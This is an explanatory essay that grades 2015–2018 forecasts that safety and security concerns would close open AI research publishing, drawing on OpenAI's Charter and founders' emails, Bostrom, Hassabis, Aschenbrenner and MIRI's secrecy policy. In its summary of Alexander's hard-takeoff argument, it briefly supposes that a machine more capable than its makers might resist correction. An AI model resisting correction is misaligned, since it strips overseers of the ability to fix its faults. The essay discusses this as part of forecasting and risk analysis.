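# Forecasts that safety and security concerns would end open publishing of AI research

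## What did open publishing in AI consist of, and what would count as its end?

Open publishing in AI research means releasing results freely and promptly, in enough detail for outsiders to check them and build on them. This was the norm from roughly 2012 to 2018, in company laboratories as well as universities. Between 2015 and 2018, several people and organisations close to AI development predicted that this norm would weaken because the work would become dangerous to share. OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, wrote in its 2018 Charter that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit worried about machines more intelligent than people, made secrecy its default that year.

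Anyone judging these predictions needs to know what researchers shared and to decide what would count as the end of that sharing. They have to decide this before looking at the outcome, or they will end up fitting the definition to what happened.

### What researchers shared

Computer scientists publish mainly through conferences, which typically accept 10 to 30% of submissions. A rejected paper used to wait months for the next deadline, but arXiv, a free online repository without peer review, lets researchers share it without waiting. Sutton and Gong (2017), in *Popularity of arXiv.org within Computer Science*, matched the papers of 63 selective conferences against the repository and found 23% of the 2017 papers there, up from 1% ten years earlier. In machine learning the share was above 60%. At ICML, one of that field's main conferences, 278 of the 427 papers accepted in 2017 were on arXiv,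 and 204 of those had appeared there before the reviewers reached a decision. These figures are probably a little low, because the matching required identical titles.

Another conference, ICLR, put every submission and review online, and grew from 67 submissions in 2013 to 647 in 2017. Researchers built on each other's results so quickly that authors sometimes presented a paper in the same session as other people's follow-up work on it.

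Publication was fast but often incomplete. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. In 2014 only 13% of the empirical papers offered their code. The share rose by about four percentage points a year up to 2018, which puts it near 30% by then. Papers with at least one author from industry documented their work less fully than purely academic ones until 2017. Researchers in these years shared mostly ideas, and a reader who wanted to rerun an experiment often had to rebuild it. Any later decline would therefore have started from well short of full openness. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), similarly described the leading developers of the time as open to a high but not maximal degree, noting that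 researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work and posted it online, and sometimes released the code.

Technology companies published their research partly to help them hire. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) recounts how they drew academics out of universities with large salaries and a promise that they could go on publishing. Bostrom explains that publications show other employers what a researcher can do, and that the most able young researchers have the most to gain from this. He adds that doing original research keeps a firm up to date with research elsewhere, and that a firm can profit from an idea its rivals copy if it owns something the idea makes more valuable. Since companies had business reasons to publish from the start, open publishing could also end for business reasons,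 even if nobody had become more afraid of the research.

### What a full account allowed

The best-known product of this period is the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) presented it as a method for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Nearly all of them worked at Google, and they published almost everything a competitor would need.

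The paper specifies the network layer by layer: six layers in each half, 512 numbers to represent each word or word fragment, eight "attention heads" that weigh how much each position in a sentence should draw on every other. It states the central operation exactly,

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are matrices computed from the text and $d_k$ is the length of the vectors being compared. It also explains the easily overlooked divisor $\sqrt{d_k}$. Without it the products grow large for long vectors, and the authors suspected that the network then receives almost no signal to learn from. The training recipe is there too. The data were public, about 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs and 36 million English–French ones. The learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) climbs for 4,000 steps and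 then falls with the inverse square root of the step number. The hardware was one machine with eight graphics processors, running for 12 hours for the base model and three and a half days for the large one. A table of variants records which choices mattered: a single attention head cost 0.9 points on the standard translation score, while a different way of encoding word positions changed next to nothing. The last page links to the code.

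Researchers outside Google soon began using and reimplementing the Transformer. By December 2017, *Sockeye* (2017), a paper on a translation toolkit of the same name, had compared Transformer systems from two other toolkits, Google's own and Marian. In April 2018, Harvard NLP's *The Annotated Transformer* (2018) rebuilt the model line by line in about 400 lines of code, because the design was reputed to be hard to implement correctly. *Design Challenges in Named Entity Transliteration* (2018) describes researchers using Google's code, largely in its default configuration, for a different task, converting names between scripts. A year later, *Neutron* (2019) reported another independent implementation with competitive performance.

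Google's rivals also benefited. *Neural Machine Translation* (2020), a review of the field, names Marian as the engine of Microsoft Translator, a direct competitor of Google's service. Albergotti credits the wide circulation of the Transformer paper with speeding up the development of large language models, including OpenAI's GPT. Anyone at Google who later wanted to argue for secrecy on commercial grounds could cite this example, which did not involve danger.

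### Four layers that can close separately

Bostrom called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions", and later writers have divided it in several ways. *Unbundling AI Openness* separates a model's weights (its trained numerical parameters), training data, architecture and operational metadata. A post published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, separates technical information, such as papers and code, from strategic information, such as goals and timelines. Four layers are enough to judge whether research publishing has ended.

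| Layer | The Transformer in 2017 | How it can close by itself |
|---|---|---|
| The existence of a paper | Public in June 2017 | The lab tells nobody that it has the result |
| The method | Architecture, settings, hardware and training time all stated | A report describes a model's abilities and omits how the lab built it |
| The artefacts: code, data, weights | Code and public data; no mention of trained weights | The lab explains the method and keeps the materials |
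| Results that AI models produce | Translations, which nobody had reason to withhold | The lab keeps a proof or a software flaw that its model found |

The importance of publishing a model's weights depends on how expensive the model is to train. Their absence hardly mattered in 2017, when anyone with eight processors could train a fresh set overnight. It matters much more when only a few companies can afford the training, because most readers then can't repeat the work even from a perfect description. A company can also open the artefact layer while keeping the method closed, by putting weights online for anyone to download but saying little about the data or the training.

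The debates of 2018 hardly touched on the results that models produce. These results need their own layer because a lab can publish or withhold them independently of everything else. It might publish a theorem its model proved but disclose nothing about the model, or describe the model in full but withhold a list of vulnerabilities the model found in other people's software.

Public access to a product does not belong to any of the four layers. A subscriber can put questions to a model and record its mistakes, but learns almost nothing about how to build one. Albergotti noted that in a single week of February 2024, Google DeepMind released its Gemini 1.5 model and OpenAI previewed its video generator Sora, while companies were sharing less information about such achievements. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive writes that the technology will give people "more capability and agency"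 (Altman 2026). These are benefits of use, and a company could deliver them without ever publishing another paper.

### Two families of motive

The safety and security concerns that the forecasts gave as their reason cover three worries. One is misuse, where a criminal or a hostile group applies published work to do harm. Bostrom points out that basic AI research yields general methods with a very wide range of applications, so a lab can rarely withhold the dangerous use and publish the rest. Another worry is that publishing speeds up a dangerous race or makes it closer. Bostrom argues that if every developer has the same algorithms, the leader has little room to slow down for safety. If making a finished system safe takes six more months, for example, a developer in a close race who takes those months may simply hand the lead to somebody less careful. MIRI had a related fear that open publishing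 would help others move towards a superintelligent machine nobody could control, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, a news report of November 2018. The third worry is theft by states, since published detail makes stolen code or weights easier to use.

Commercial reasons for withholding research concern rivals, revenue and legal exposure. Bostrom gives the standard economic argument that if a firm cannot keep an idea to itself, it has trouble capturing the idea's value and so has less reason to pay for the research. Coakley and colleagues likewise cite protecting intellectual property as a reason for industry authors to withhold code. Publishing a list of training data can also create legal exposure, because it can help a copyright holder or a privacy regulator build a case.

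These motives can be defined separately but are hard to tell apart in practice. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists code tied to proprietary infrastructure, private data and systems open to misuse in a single sentence, as things developers might legitimately hesitate to release. "Security" can mean protection from a foreign intelligence service or from a commercial competitor. The race argument is the hardest case, because it holds that the world benefits if the leading company keeps its lead, which the company's investors already wanted.

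### The resolution criteria

A forecast's resolution criteria are the conditions under which it counts as true or false. Here they are whether open publishing ended, whether safety and security concerns caused it to end, and whether it ended when predicted.

The end of open publishing can be defined at three thresholds, from weak to strong. *Reduced sharing* means that the labs in question share less than they did in 2018 on at least one of the four layers. *Closed flagships* means that frontier labs, the companies training the most capable models, release their leading models without publishing enough about the methods for a competent outsider with enough money to repeat the work. *Closed field* means that AI researchers generally, including those in universities, have stopped publishing openly. OpenAI's Charter said that concerns would "reduce" its publishing, so reduced sharing would be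 enough to fulfil that forecast.

Conference statistics bear mainly on the closed-field threshold. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of empirical papers with code had risen to 69% by 2024, but this count excludes papers that companies withhold. They suggest that the industry papers still appearing may be essentially academic work, or work whose materials no longer give their owners a competitive advantage. Published papers can therefore become more open while companies become more secretive about their flagship models.

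When a lab withholds work, a forecast is right about the cause if the lab would have published that work had it been harmless. If the lab would have withheld it anyway, the forecast earns no credit for cause. This includes cases where the work was both dangerous and too valuable to give away, and either reason would have been enough to withhold it, because removing the danger would have changed nothing. A more lenient judge might give half credit in those cases, but I think the stricter rule suits the forecasts better, since they said danger would reduce publishing, not merely that danger would be present.

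Nobody can observe whether a lab would have published a dangerous result if it had been harmless, so the evidence is indirect. It includes what the lab does with harmless research, whether it publishes withheld work once the danger has passed, and what reason it gave at the time for withholding it. Anthropic told Albergotti that it publishes all its safety research but withholds findings on capabilities for competitive reasons. If that is accurate, it would withhold those findings even if they were harmless.

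Timing asks when each threshold was crossed, and whether that fits the horizon the forecaster gave.

### Forecasts without dates, and forecasts about oneself

Most of the forecasts gave no deadline, which limits how precisely anyone can grade them. The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who says 70% scores $(0.7-1)^2=0.09$ if the event happens and $(0.7-0)^2=0.49$ if it does not; lower is better. OpenAI wrote only that its publishing would decrease "in the future", so there is no probability to put in the formula. Without a deadline, the outcome could be scored as 1 but never as 0, because in any year when the labs are still publishing freely, a defender can reply that the time has not come yet. Timing can still be judged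 by the order of events, above all by whether serious danger came before the secrecy or after it.

OpenAI was also forecasting its own behaviour, so its statement was partly a prediction and partly a plan, and outsiders cannot easily separate the two. When Axios asked about the Charter in 2018, OpenAI's policy director Jack Clark said, in the reporter's paraphrase, that the organisation was in the early stages of fulfilling "the goal", a word that suits a plan better than a prediction.

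If OpenAI did publish less afterwards, that alone is weak evidence of foresight, since OpenAI could simply decide to publish less. Its later explanations are also weak evidence about the cause, because a lab that has announced in advance that safety will lead it to publish less can cite safety as a respectable reason when it has a different one. The behaviour of labs that OpenAI did not control is a better test of whether it understood where the field was going, even though the sentence in the Charter covers only "our traditional publishing".

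## Who forecast that danger would close AI research, and what exactly did they say?

OpenAI's founders were discussing what to withhold before they had a laboratory. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects their correspondence, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and the company's own blog. In June 2015 Sam Altman described his planned project to Musk and proposed "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". In November he suggested a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone could release technology that might endanger humanity. Musk's reply dealt with pay and company structure and did not address the bylaw.

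The founders promised more in public. When they announced OpenAI that December, the journalist Steven Levy asked Altman whether its work might surpass human intelligence. Altman expected that it would, and said, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." Levy also asked whether this would empower a Dr. Evil. Altman thought it far more likely that many AI systems, mostly used by decent people, would restrain the occasional bad actor. This was as firm a forecast as anyone made in the period, and it implied that openness would be permanent.

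Within days, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, quoted the interview in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay about it on his blog Slate Star Codex. The essay became the common reference for people who thought AI research should no longer be published openly.

### The hard-takeoff argument

A hard takeoff is a jump in a machine's ability out of all proportion to the research behind it. In Alexander's example, a program is as clever as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and started building a ring around the sun. He thought this possible because evolution had done something similar. On a rough scale of the evolutionary work behind each brain, he put cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and modern humans at 100, so almost all the differences that matter in practice fall near the top.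 If a few basic principles are enough to build a program as clever as a cow, simulating more neurons might be enough to bring it to human level.

Alexander also assumed that a safe machine takes longer to build than an unsafe one. Programs rarely work as intended the first time, and even Google Maps, after years of correction, had occasionally given directions that led off a cliff. Google can correct its maps, but a machine more capable than its makers might resist correction, so they would have to find its faults while it was still only about as intelligent as a cow. If its intelligence then jumped suddenly, those early tests might no longer be of much use.

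He then imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his machine for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If they start even, Dr. Amoral wins because he skips the testing. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him a head start. But if Dr. Good publishes as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download the work and catch up, and the most careless person able to build the machine then determines when it arrives.

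Alexander conceded that OpenAI's approach made the most sense if progress was slow and control was easy. His argument depends on both a hard takeoff and a difficult control problem. It also depends on Dr. Amoral lacking knowledge rather than hardware, which Alexander took for granted by giving him a supercomputer. Bill Hibbard, who had petitioned for open-source AI, addressed this point in his reply, *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He started from the scale of computing that the first human-level AI would require, and wanted public opinion to turn against large secret projects.

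Alexander argued that laboratories should close their research, but he did not predict that they would. He ended by hoping that OpenAI had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". His expectations were gloomier. People in the field had given him the impression that a race was heating up, and he suspected that OpenAI was giving its work away in desperation to get help from academics and open-source programmers. If competition was already that fierce, there was little reason to expect anyone to hold back out of caution.

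### An exchange of emails in January 2016

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, sent Musk an email that cited Alexander's essay and warned that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. Hassabis's name was blacked out in earlier copies of the email but appears in the version from the court record in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). As the head of OpenAI's main rival, he had reasons both to favour and to oppose OpenAI's openness. DeepMind could read whatever OpenAI published, but it was also competing for researchers whom OpenAI hoped to attract by being open.

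Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, answered within the hour. He summarised Alexander's argument fairly, but specified that the unscrupulous builder would need an overwhelming amount of hardware. As OpenAI came closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy "in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

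Sutskever's message is the best evidence among these forecasts of what someone at a leading laboratory privately believed. He was writing to three colleagues, with no public to impress, and he said how openness would change, what would prompt the change, and why. But he was answering an argument about safety, so his answer naturally focused on safety. OpenAI was also a nonprofit with nothing to sell, and protecting revenue had hardly come up.

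The parenthesis makes the forecast harder to score. Sutskever had a reason for closing that would grow stronger as AI approached, and a separate reason for staying open that he expected to last only for a time. If a laboratory following his reasoning closed, outsiders could not tell whether its work had become dangerous or whether, with the danger unchanged, it had become rich or famous enough to hire without publishing.

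OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in a blog post answering Musk's lawsuit. The quotation in the body of the post started after the sentence on hard takeoff and stopped just before the parenthesis, so it left out which danger Sutskever meant and why he wanted to share in the meantime.

In March 2016 a fact-checker for Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted an answer and sent it to Musk for approval. He wrote that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Musk thought this sounded good. Brockman's statement is weaker than Sutskever's because he used "might" instead of "will" and suggested only a delay, while Sutskever spoke of not sharing the science at all.

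### Bostrom's case for opening early and closing late

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, worked out the reasoning in more detail in an article on openness, which he issued as a technical report in 2016 and published in a journal in 2017. He asked which policy would be best for the world, and his answer depends on how far ahead one looks.

He expected openness to do good in the short run. Any number of people can use an algorithm at once, so publishing one spreads the state of the art at almost no cost. But he expected the gain to be small because so much AI research was already public.

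Over a period long enough for new research to reach practical use, the effect of openness on progress depends on who chooses it. A law or social norm that made every firm publish would remove some of the profit that funds research, but it would also save firms from duplicating each other's work, and Bostrom could not say which effect would be larger. If a single laboratory shares more than is in its commercial interest, rivals keep most of their incentives, and he thought progress would probably speed up a little. He was uncertain even about this, and cites an economic model in which philanthropic giveaways drive out so much commercial research that growth falls.

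His long-term concerns were two problems. The control problem is how to make very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get whoever commands such AI to use it for the common good. He gave fairly little weight to faster progress in itself. He gave much more to how close the race is, because a developer in a close race would lose by accepting a delay or a handicap, such as a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

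The number of rivals matters too, since it takes only one to go ahead without safeguards. Bostrom gives no figures, but a simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose each developer near the front has an independent 10% chance of proceeding recklessly. With $n$ developers, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-0.1)^n,$$

which is 27% for three developers and 88% for twenty. Publishing algorithms and code moves the world towards the larger number.

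Bostrom also doubted Altman's answer to Levy that many AI systems would keep one another in check. He argued that developers who all start from the same published code may build machines with the same flaw. Even if the machines did balance one another, people might not benefit, just as competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived beside them.

In his analysis, a long-run benefit of openness is that outsiders can examine a system's safety. Developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about power, because they soon notice if a system is weak but may see no sign that it is unsafe. Sharing safety techniques therefore seemed to him "unambiguously good", as long as it did not reveal too much else.

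Bostrom concluded from this that a project could start open and close at the appropriate moment. If dangerous AI is still far off, today's research will have spread by the time it matters even if it is first kept secret, so secrecy now gains nothing. But he also noted that if a laboratory can withdraw its openness whenever it likes, nobody can rely on that openness as a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Such a promise was a main reason for wanting openness.

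Bostrom called his conclusions "tentative and preliminary", and he did not forecast that any laboratory would follow this policy. His reasoning implies that a laboratory closing for safety should do so late, when the hazardous stage is near, and should withhold methods for making AI more capable while keeping safety work open. A company protecting its income, by contrast, would have reason to close as soon as it had something to sell.

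Not everybody worried about AI risk agreed with him. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that the safety community was divided and that many in it feared closed development would concentrate the power to build general AI and choose its values. On the other side, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* extended the race argument, saying that by sharing its results, OpenAI was making it easier for others to become close competitors of DeepMind, and that some of them might care less about safety than either laboratory did.

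These writers were part of the same discussion. Alexander drew on Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence*, Hassabis sent Alexander's essay to Musk, Sutskever responded to it, and Bostrom thanked Hassabis and two of his DeepMind colleagues for comments on the 2017 article. Several of them favoured closing at some point, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the view separately.

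### The Charter sentence

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018 and said the document reflected strategy it had refined over the previous two years, which would mean the work began around the time of Brockman's draft for Wired. The prediction, which is worded more carefully than it first appears, comes at the end, in a passage on providing "public goods".

In its charter, OpenAI said it was then "publishing most of our AI research". That was already less than the "anything" Altman had promised in 2015.

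In its Charter, OpenAI wrote that it "expect[s]" to publish less, but elsewhere it used the stronger phrase "we commit". For example, it committed to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It said a typical trigger for this would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. It gave no trigger for publishing less and didn't say who would decide.

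OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing", and gave no other cause. It also wrote that it would need "substantial resources" and had to be "on the cutting edge" of AI capabilities. Both are ordinary competitive reasons for secrecy, but the Charter does not connect either with publishing. The nearest thing to an explanation is OpenAI's fear that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for precautions, which is Bostrom's argument in brief.

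The word "concerns" includes mistaken ones, so a laboratory that withholds harmless work because it wrongly believes the work is dangerous still fulfils the forecast. To judge why a laboratory withheld its work, we therefore need to know what it believed at the time.

The last clause adds that these concerns would increase "the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research". Read literally, this is hardly a forecast of behaviour, because sharing can become more important without becoming more common. The natural reading is that OpenAI expected to publish less about making AI capable and to put more effort into sharing work on making it safe. Bostrom's analysis recommends the same pattern. The second part of this prediction could fail even if OpenAI did publish less about capabilities.

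Jack Clark also gave no timetable when Axios asked him about MIRI's new secrecy in November 2018. He thought the step useful, "if only so that it generates data for the community" about the consequences, and said MIRI's questions about when to keep research private were worth debating. He spoke as if it were an experiment whose result he did not know, which suggests less certainty than the Charter's "will reduce".

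Eight years later, in a statement of 26 April 2026, Altman set out a new set of principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of the five deals with publishing research, and he does not mention the Charter or the sharing of safety, policy and standards research. That June, in its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said the same five principles guide its work. The Charter was still on the company's website that month, with its sentence on publishing intact. OpenAI had therefore neither withdrawn the forecast nor repeated it, although Altman had promised in April to be transparent about when, how and why the company's operating principles change.

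Altman does mention one release that was delayed because of danger. OpenAI was nervous about publishing the weights of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, which he now calls "a misplaced worry". He credits that worry with leading the company to what he calls iterative deployment, in which society meets each new level of capability in turn and learns to deal with it. OpenAI's answer to growing danger in the Charter was partly to publish less, but in the 2026 statement it is to release systems step by step, do safety research and cooperate with governments, all of which a company can do with or without explaining how its systems work.

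### Restatements in 2023 and 2024

Hassabis returned to the subject in January 2023, this time as the head of a laboratory that published a great deal. In Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023), he described a debate inside DeepMind about the Chinchilla paper, which showed that developers had trained many leading models inefficiently and explained how to get more capability from the same computing power. DeepMind's internal ethics board discussed whether publishing it would be unethical, because less scrupulous firms might use it to release more powerful systems without proper safeguards. Alexander had raised a similar concern with his example of Dr. Amoral. DeepMind published the paper in early 2022, partly because, as Hassabis put it, "we weren't the only people to know".

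He told Time that this might have to change and that "we have to start thinking about the freeloaders", meaning those, including nation states, who read the published research without contributing to it. In the magazine's paraphrase, he suggested that the industry's culture of open publishing might soon need to end, which is the closest any of these forecasts came to a date.

Hassabis's reason is only partly about security. People who take ideas without giving any back do no obvious harm to the public, so objecting to them is a complaint about business or fairness. It becomes a security concern only when the reader is a hostile government. Three years later, in an interview with Albergotti (2026), *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, he instead emphasized "so much commercial pressure", which he said meant companies could no longer share some things as openly.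 He found this a shame but understandable.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made foreign espionage the centre of his case. He wrote about it in Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, part of a book-length manuscript that he released on 4 June 2024, a date given by Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*. Aschenbrenner wanted American laboratories to protect two things, the weights of their models and their "algorithmic secrets", meaning the technical ideas that make training work better. He thought the ideas more urgent. By his estimate, better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, so a lead of $t$ years is worth a factor of

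$$10^{0.5t}$$

in computing power. Two years come to a factor of 10 and four years to a factor of 100. A rival who stole the ideas, or simply read them in a paper, would gain as much as from building a data centre that many times larger.

Aschenbrenner wrote that everything had been published until a couple of years earlier, but that the leading laboratories had already stopped publishing their advances. He forecast that the United States government would "eventually, inevitably" demand a security crackdown, at the latest on the brink of superintelligence. He thought AGI was a real possibility within three or four years.

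Aschenbrenner's own description of security at these companies makes it doubtful that they stopped publishing because they feared spies. He compared their security to that of a random startup. He said that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks, and that staff discussed their work at parties in San Francisco. A company that stopped publishing for fear of a foreign intelligence service would presumably tighten its security too. Aschenbrenner was arguing for tighter security and had reason to emphasize the weaknesses, but if he was even roughly right, these companies were behaving more like firms keeping their results from rivals.

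He supported his forecast with the example of nuclear fission. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to withhold their results from Nazi Germany. Most of them rebuffed him, and Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics, but physicists later adopted secrecy. The episode shows that scientists with a strong tradition of openness can give it up when they see a serious enough danger. It is a weaker guide to why AI companies would stop publishing, because Szilard's colleagues had no product to protect.

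### The case that laboratories could not afford to close

The main contrary expectation was that a secretive laboratory would lose its best people, because researchers want to show what they can do, a motive that Bostrom described. Sutskever relied on this expectation when he called openness the right strategy for recruitment in the "short and possibly medium term", which implies that he expected recruitment to depend less on openness later. Neither predicted that closed laboratories would fail.

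The founders' emails show why the freedom to publish mattered to them in early 2016. OpenAI was offering new researchers a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000. One candidate was earning about $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock, and another had $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google. In his draft of the launch announcement, Musk admitted that the pay was low and hoped that the goal and the structure would matter more to the best researchers. The freedom to publish was something OpenAI could offer them at little expense.

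Apple had a reputation for secrecy, so it looks like a test of whether secrecy hurts hiring. Brockman wrote in February 2016 that Apple was "a bit desperate", offering people $550,000 in cash, and that he did not think anyone good was accepting. He gave no reason and did not mention publishing. The Google and Facebook offers in the same email were larger in total, unless Apple was adding a lot of stock, so money may explain Apple's difficulty as well as secrecy does. The salaries also show a weakness in the forecast, because if researchers regard publication as part of their pay, a rich enough company can offer them more money to give it up.

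A related expectation was that secretive laboratories would fall behind because they were cut off from the exchange of ideas. Bostrom's analysis supports this only for small laboratories and implies that secrecy should benefit very large ones. If development is completely closed, every developer has to make all the discoveries itself, and its chance of winning grows faster than its size, whereas if development is open and the winner is whoever adds the last idea to a common stock, the chance grows roughly in proportion to size. If all the leading companies become secretive at the same time, the whole field may slow down without any of them falling behind the others. Hassabis said something close to this in 2026, though people at top laboratories had told Albergotti that secrecy made little difference because staff moved between companies so quickly.

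Bostrom thought openness could also last if it became a norm, or if developers made commitments "that they cannot later easily back out of". OpenAI was the obvious candidate because of its name. But within a month of the launch, Sutskever explained that "open" referred to the benefits of AI and not to the science, so the name was no barrier to closing the research, at least among the founders.

### The forecasts side by side

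The forecasts differed more in the danger they named than in what they predicted. Sutskever had in mind a careless builder and a sudden jump in AI's ability, Hassabis later cited freeloaders and states, and Aschenbrenner cited spies. OpenAI's 2018 phrase is broad enough to cover nearly all of these dangers, so it is the easiest to confirm and the least informative about what OpenAI foresaw. Nobody gave a probability or date for the closing of research, so the last column gives each person's confidence in his own words.

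| Date and source | What would change | Stated reason | When | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015, Altman, quoted by Slate Star Codex | Nothing: OpenAI's work stays available to everyone | Many AI systems restrain bad actors | No end date | Firm: "will be" |
| December 2015, Alexander | No prediction; AI findings should probably not be open | Hard takeoff and the control problem | Before powerful AI exists | Conditional on both dangers |
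| January 2016, Sutskever, email | OpenAI becomes less open | Hard takeoff in careless hands | As AI comes closer | Firm: "will make sense" |
| March 2016, Brockman, draft answer | OpenAI may delay sharing some technology | Potential danger | "Longer-term" | Weak: "might" |
| 2016–2017, Bostrom | No prediction; a project could start open and then close | A closer race leaves less room for safety | When the critical stage nears | "Tentative" |
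| April 2018, OpenAI Charter | OpenAI publishes less; sharing safety, policy and standards work matters more | Safety and security concerns | "In the future" | Fairly firm: "we expect" |
| January 2023, Hassabis, paraphrased by Time | The industry's open publishing ends | Freeloaders, including nation states | "Soon" | Weak: "may" |
| June 2024, Aschenbrenner | The US government imposes strict secrecy | Foreign espionage | By the brink of superintelligence | Very firm: "inevitably" |

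## What happened at MIRI after it stopped publishing by default?

MIRI works on AI alignment, the problem of making very capable AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its results private, which Axios called the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about dangerous research. MIRI also predicted how secrecy would affect its work, and its later reports allow a partial check of those predictions.

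### The research that MIRI closed

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, called the aim of its research "deconfusion" and used infinity to explain the idea in the announcement. At ten, he could not think clearly about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, or what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. By twenty he could, because he had learned concepts that mathematicians had worked out since 1700. He thought that people, himself included, were still similarly confused when they talked about "optimization" or about aiming a powerful AI system at a chosen task.

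One of MIRI's earlier results, logical induction, is a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Practising AI researchers had no use for it, and Soares did not expect them to. He was excited because nobody could have written down any such theory a few years earlier.

In 2017 MIRI started a new line of research that relied on building software as well as on mathematics. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method of many small corrections that developers use to train nearly all modern AI. MIRI wanted the alternative to be understandable from the start, even if it was slower. It announced these aims but kept the technical details private.

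### Why MIRI closed it

Under the new rule, which MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default", it would keep most results internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI gave five reasons, three of which it could have given even if publication had been perfectly safe. It was in a hurry, because it thought AI might cause a catastrophe and did not know how much time was left. It thought its half-formed ideas would be of little use to others, and compared them to Michael Faraday's notes on electromagnetism, which ran to hundreds of pages before James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. It also expected to make faster progress if its researchers spent less time explaining and defending their ideas.

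MIRI also feared that its insights might help others build more capable AI. Soares explained that MIRI could not tell in advance whether its results would resemble interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so the user knows how large the error can be. It doesn't make computers faster, and theories like it would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to how researchers arrived at the programs that can. MIRI thought the consequences of an insight might take five or ten years to appear, so it favoured "potentially very long delays".

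The fifth reason was that the new rule let researchers discuss an idea at once and check it for danger only before it left MIRI. While MIRI published freely, they felt they had to check an idea before telling even a colleague, and Soares reported that he and others shied away from whole areas of thought as a result. He said the change had helped even when the fears later seemed "paranoid or silly", so it could benefit worried researchers even if their research was not dangerous.

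Soares's evidence was that researchers said they could think more freely at closed retreats. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that alignment retreats presumably get much of their energy from being new and short. If so, some of the benefit Soares attributed to secrecy may have come from the retreats' novelty and brevity.

Even if MIRI had been sure its work was harmless, it would probably have published less for a while, because writing up unfinished ideas takes time. But it also wrote that results resembling interval arithmetic should spread as widely as possible, especially once they were easy to explain. Fear of danger therefore best explains why it would withhold finished results.

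Fear that its research could be dangerous is a weaker explanation for why MIRI stopped publishing by default in 2018. Anna Salamon, a member of its board, recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was safe before releasing it, so the fear predated the policy. Recent progress in machine learning had alarmed some of the staff. But MIRI said the drawbacks of secrecy had kept it from adopting the policy years earlier, and that it could now accept them because it was less short of money and outreach no longer seemed to be what it did best.

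MIRI announced a decision about its own work and made no forecast about other laboratories. Soares said he was describing how he thought about the choice, not trying to persuade others in his position to make it. Bostrom and OpenAI's Charter both treated safety research as something to share, whereas MIRI withheld research done purely for safety, because it thought insights into alignment and capabilities were too close to separate reliably. Bostrom's argument supports closing late, when dangerous AI is near, but MIRI thought its secrecy mattered most if AGI was still far off, since others would then have time to turn its ideas into more capable systems. If deep learning was already close to AGI, MIRI's theories would probably make little difference to capabilities.

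### Did secrecy speed up the research?

MIRI expected the policy to cause "a significant net speed-up" in its research. It gave no figure or date, so the prediction is hard to test.

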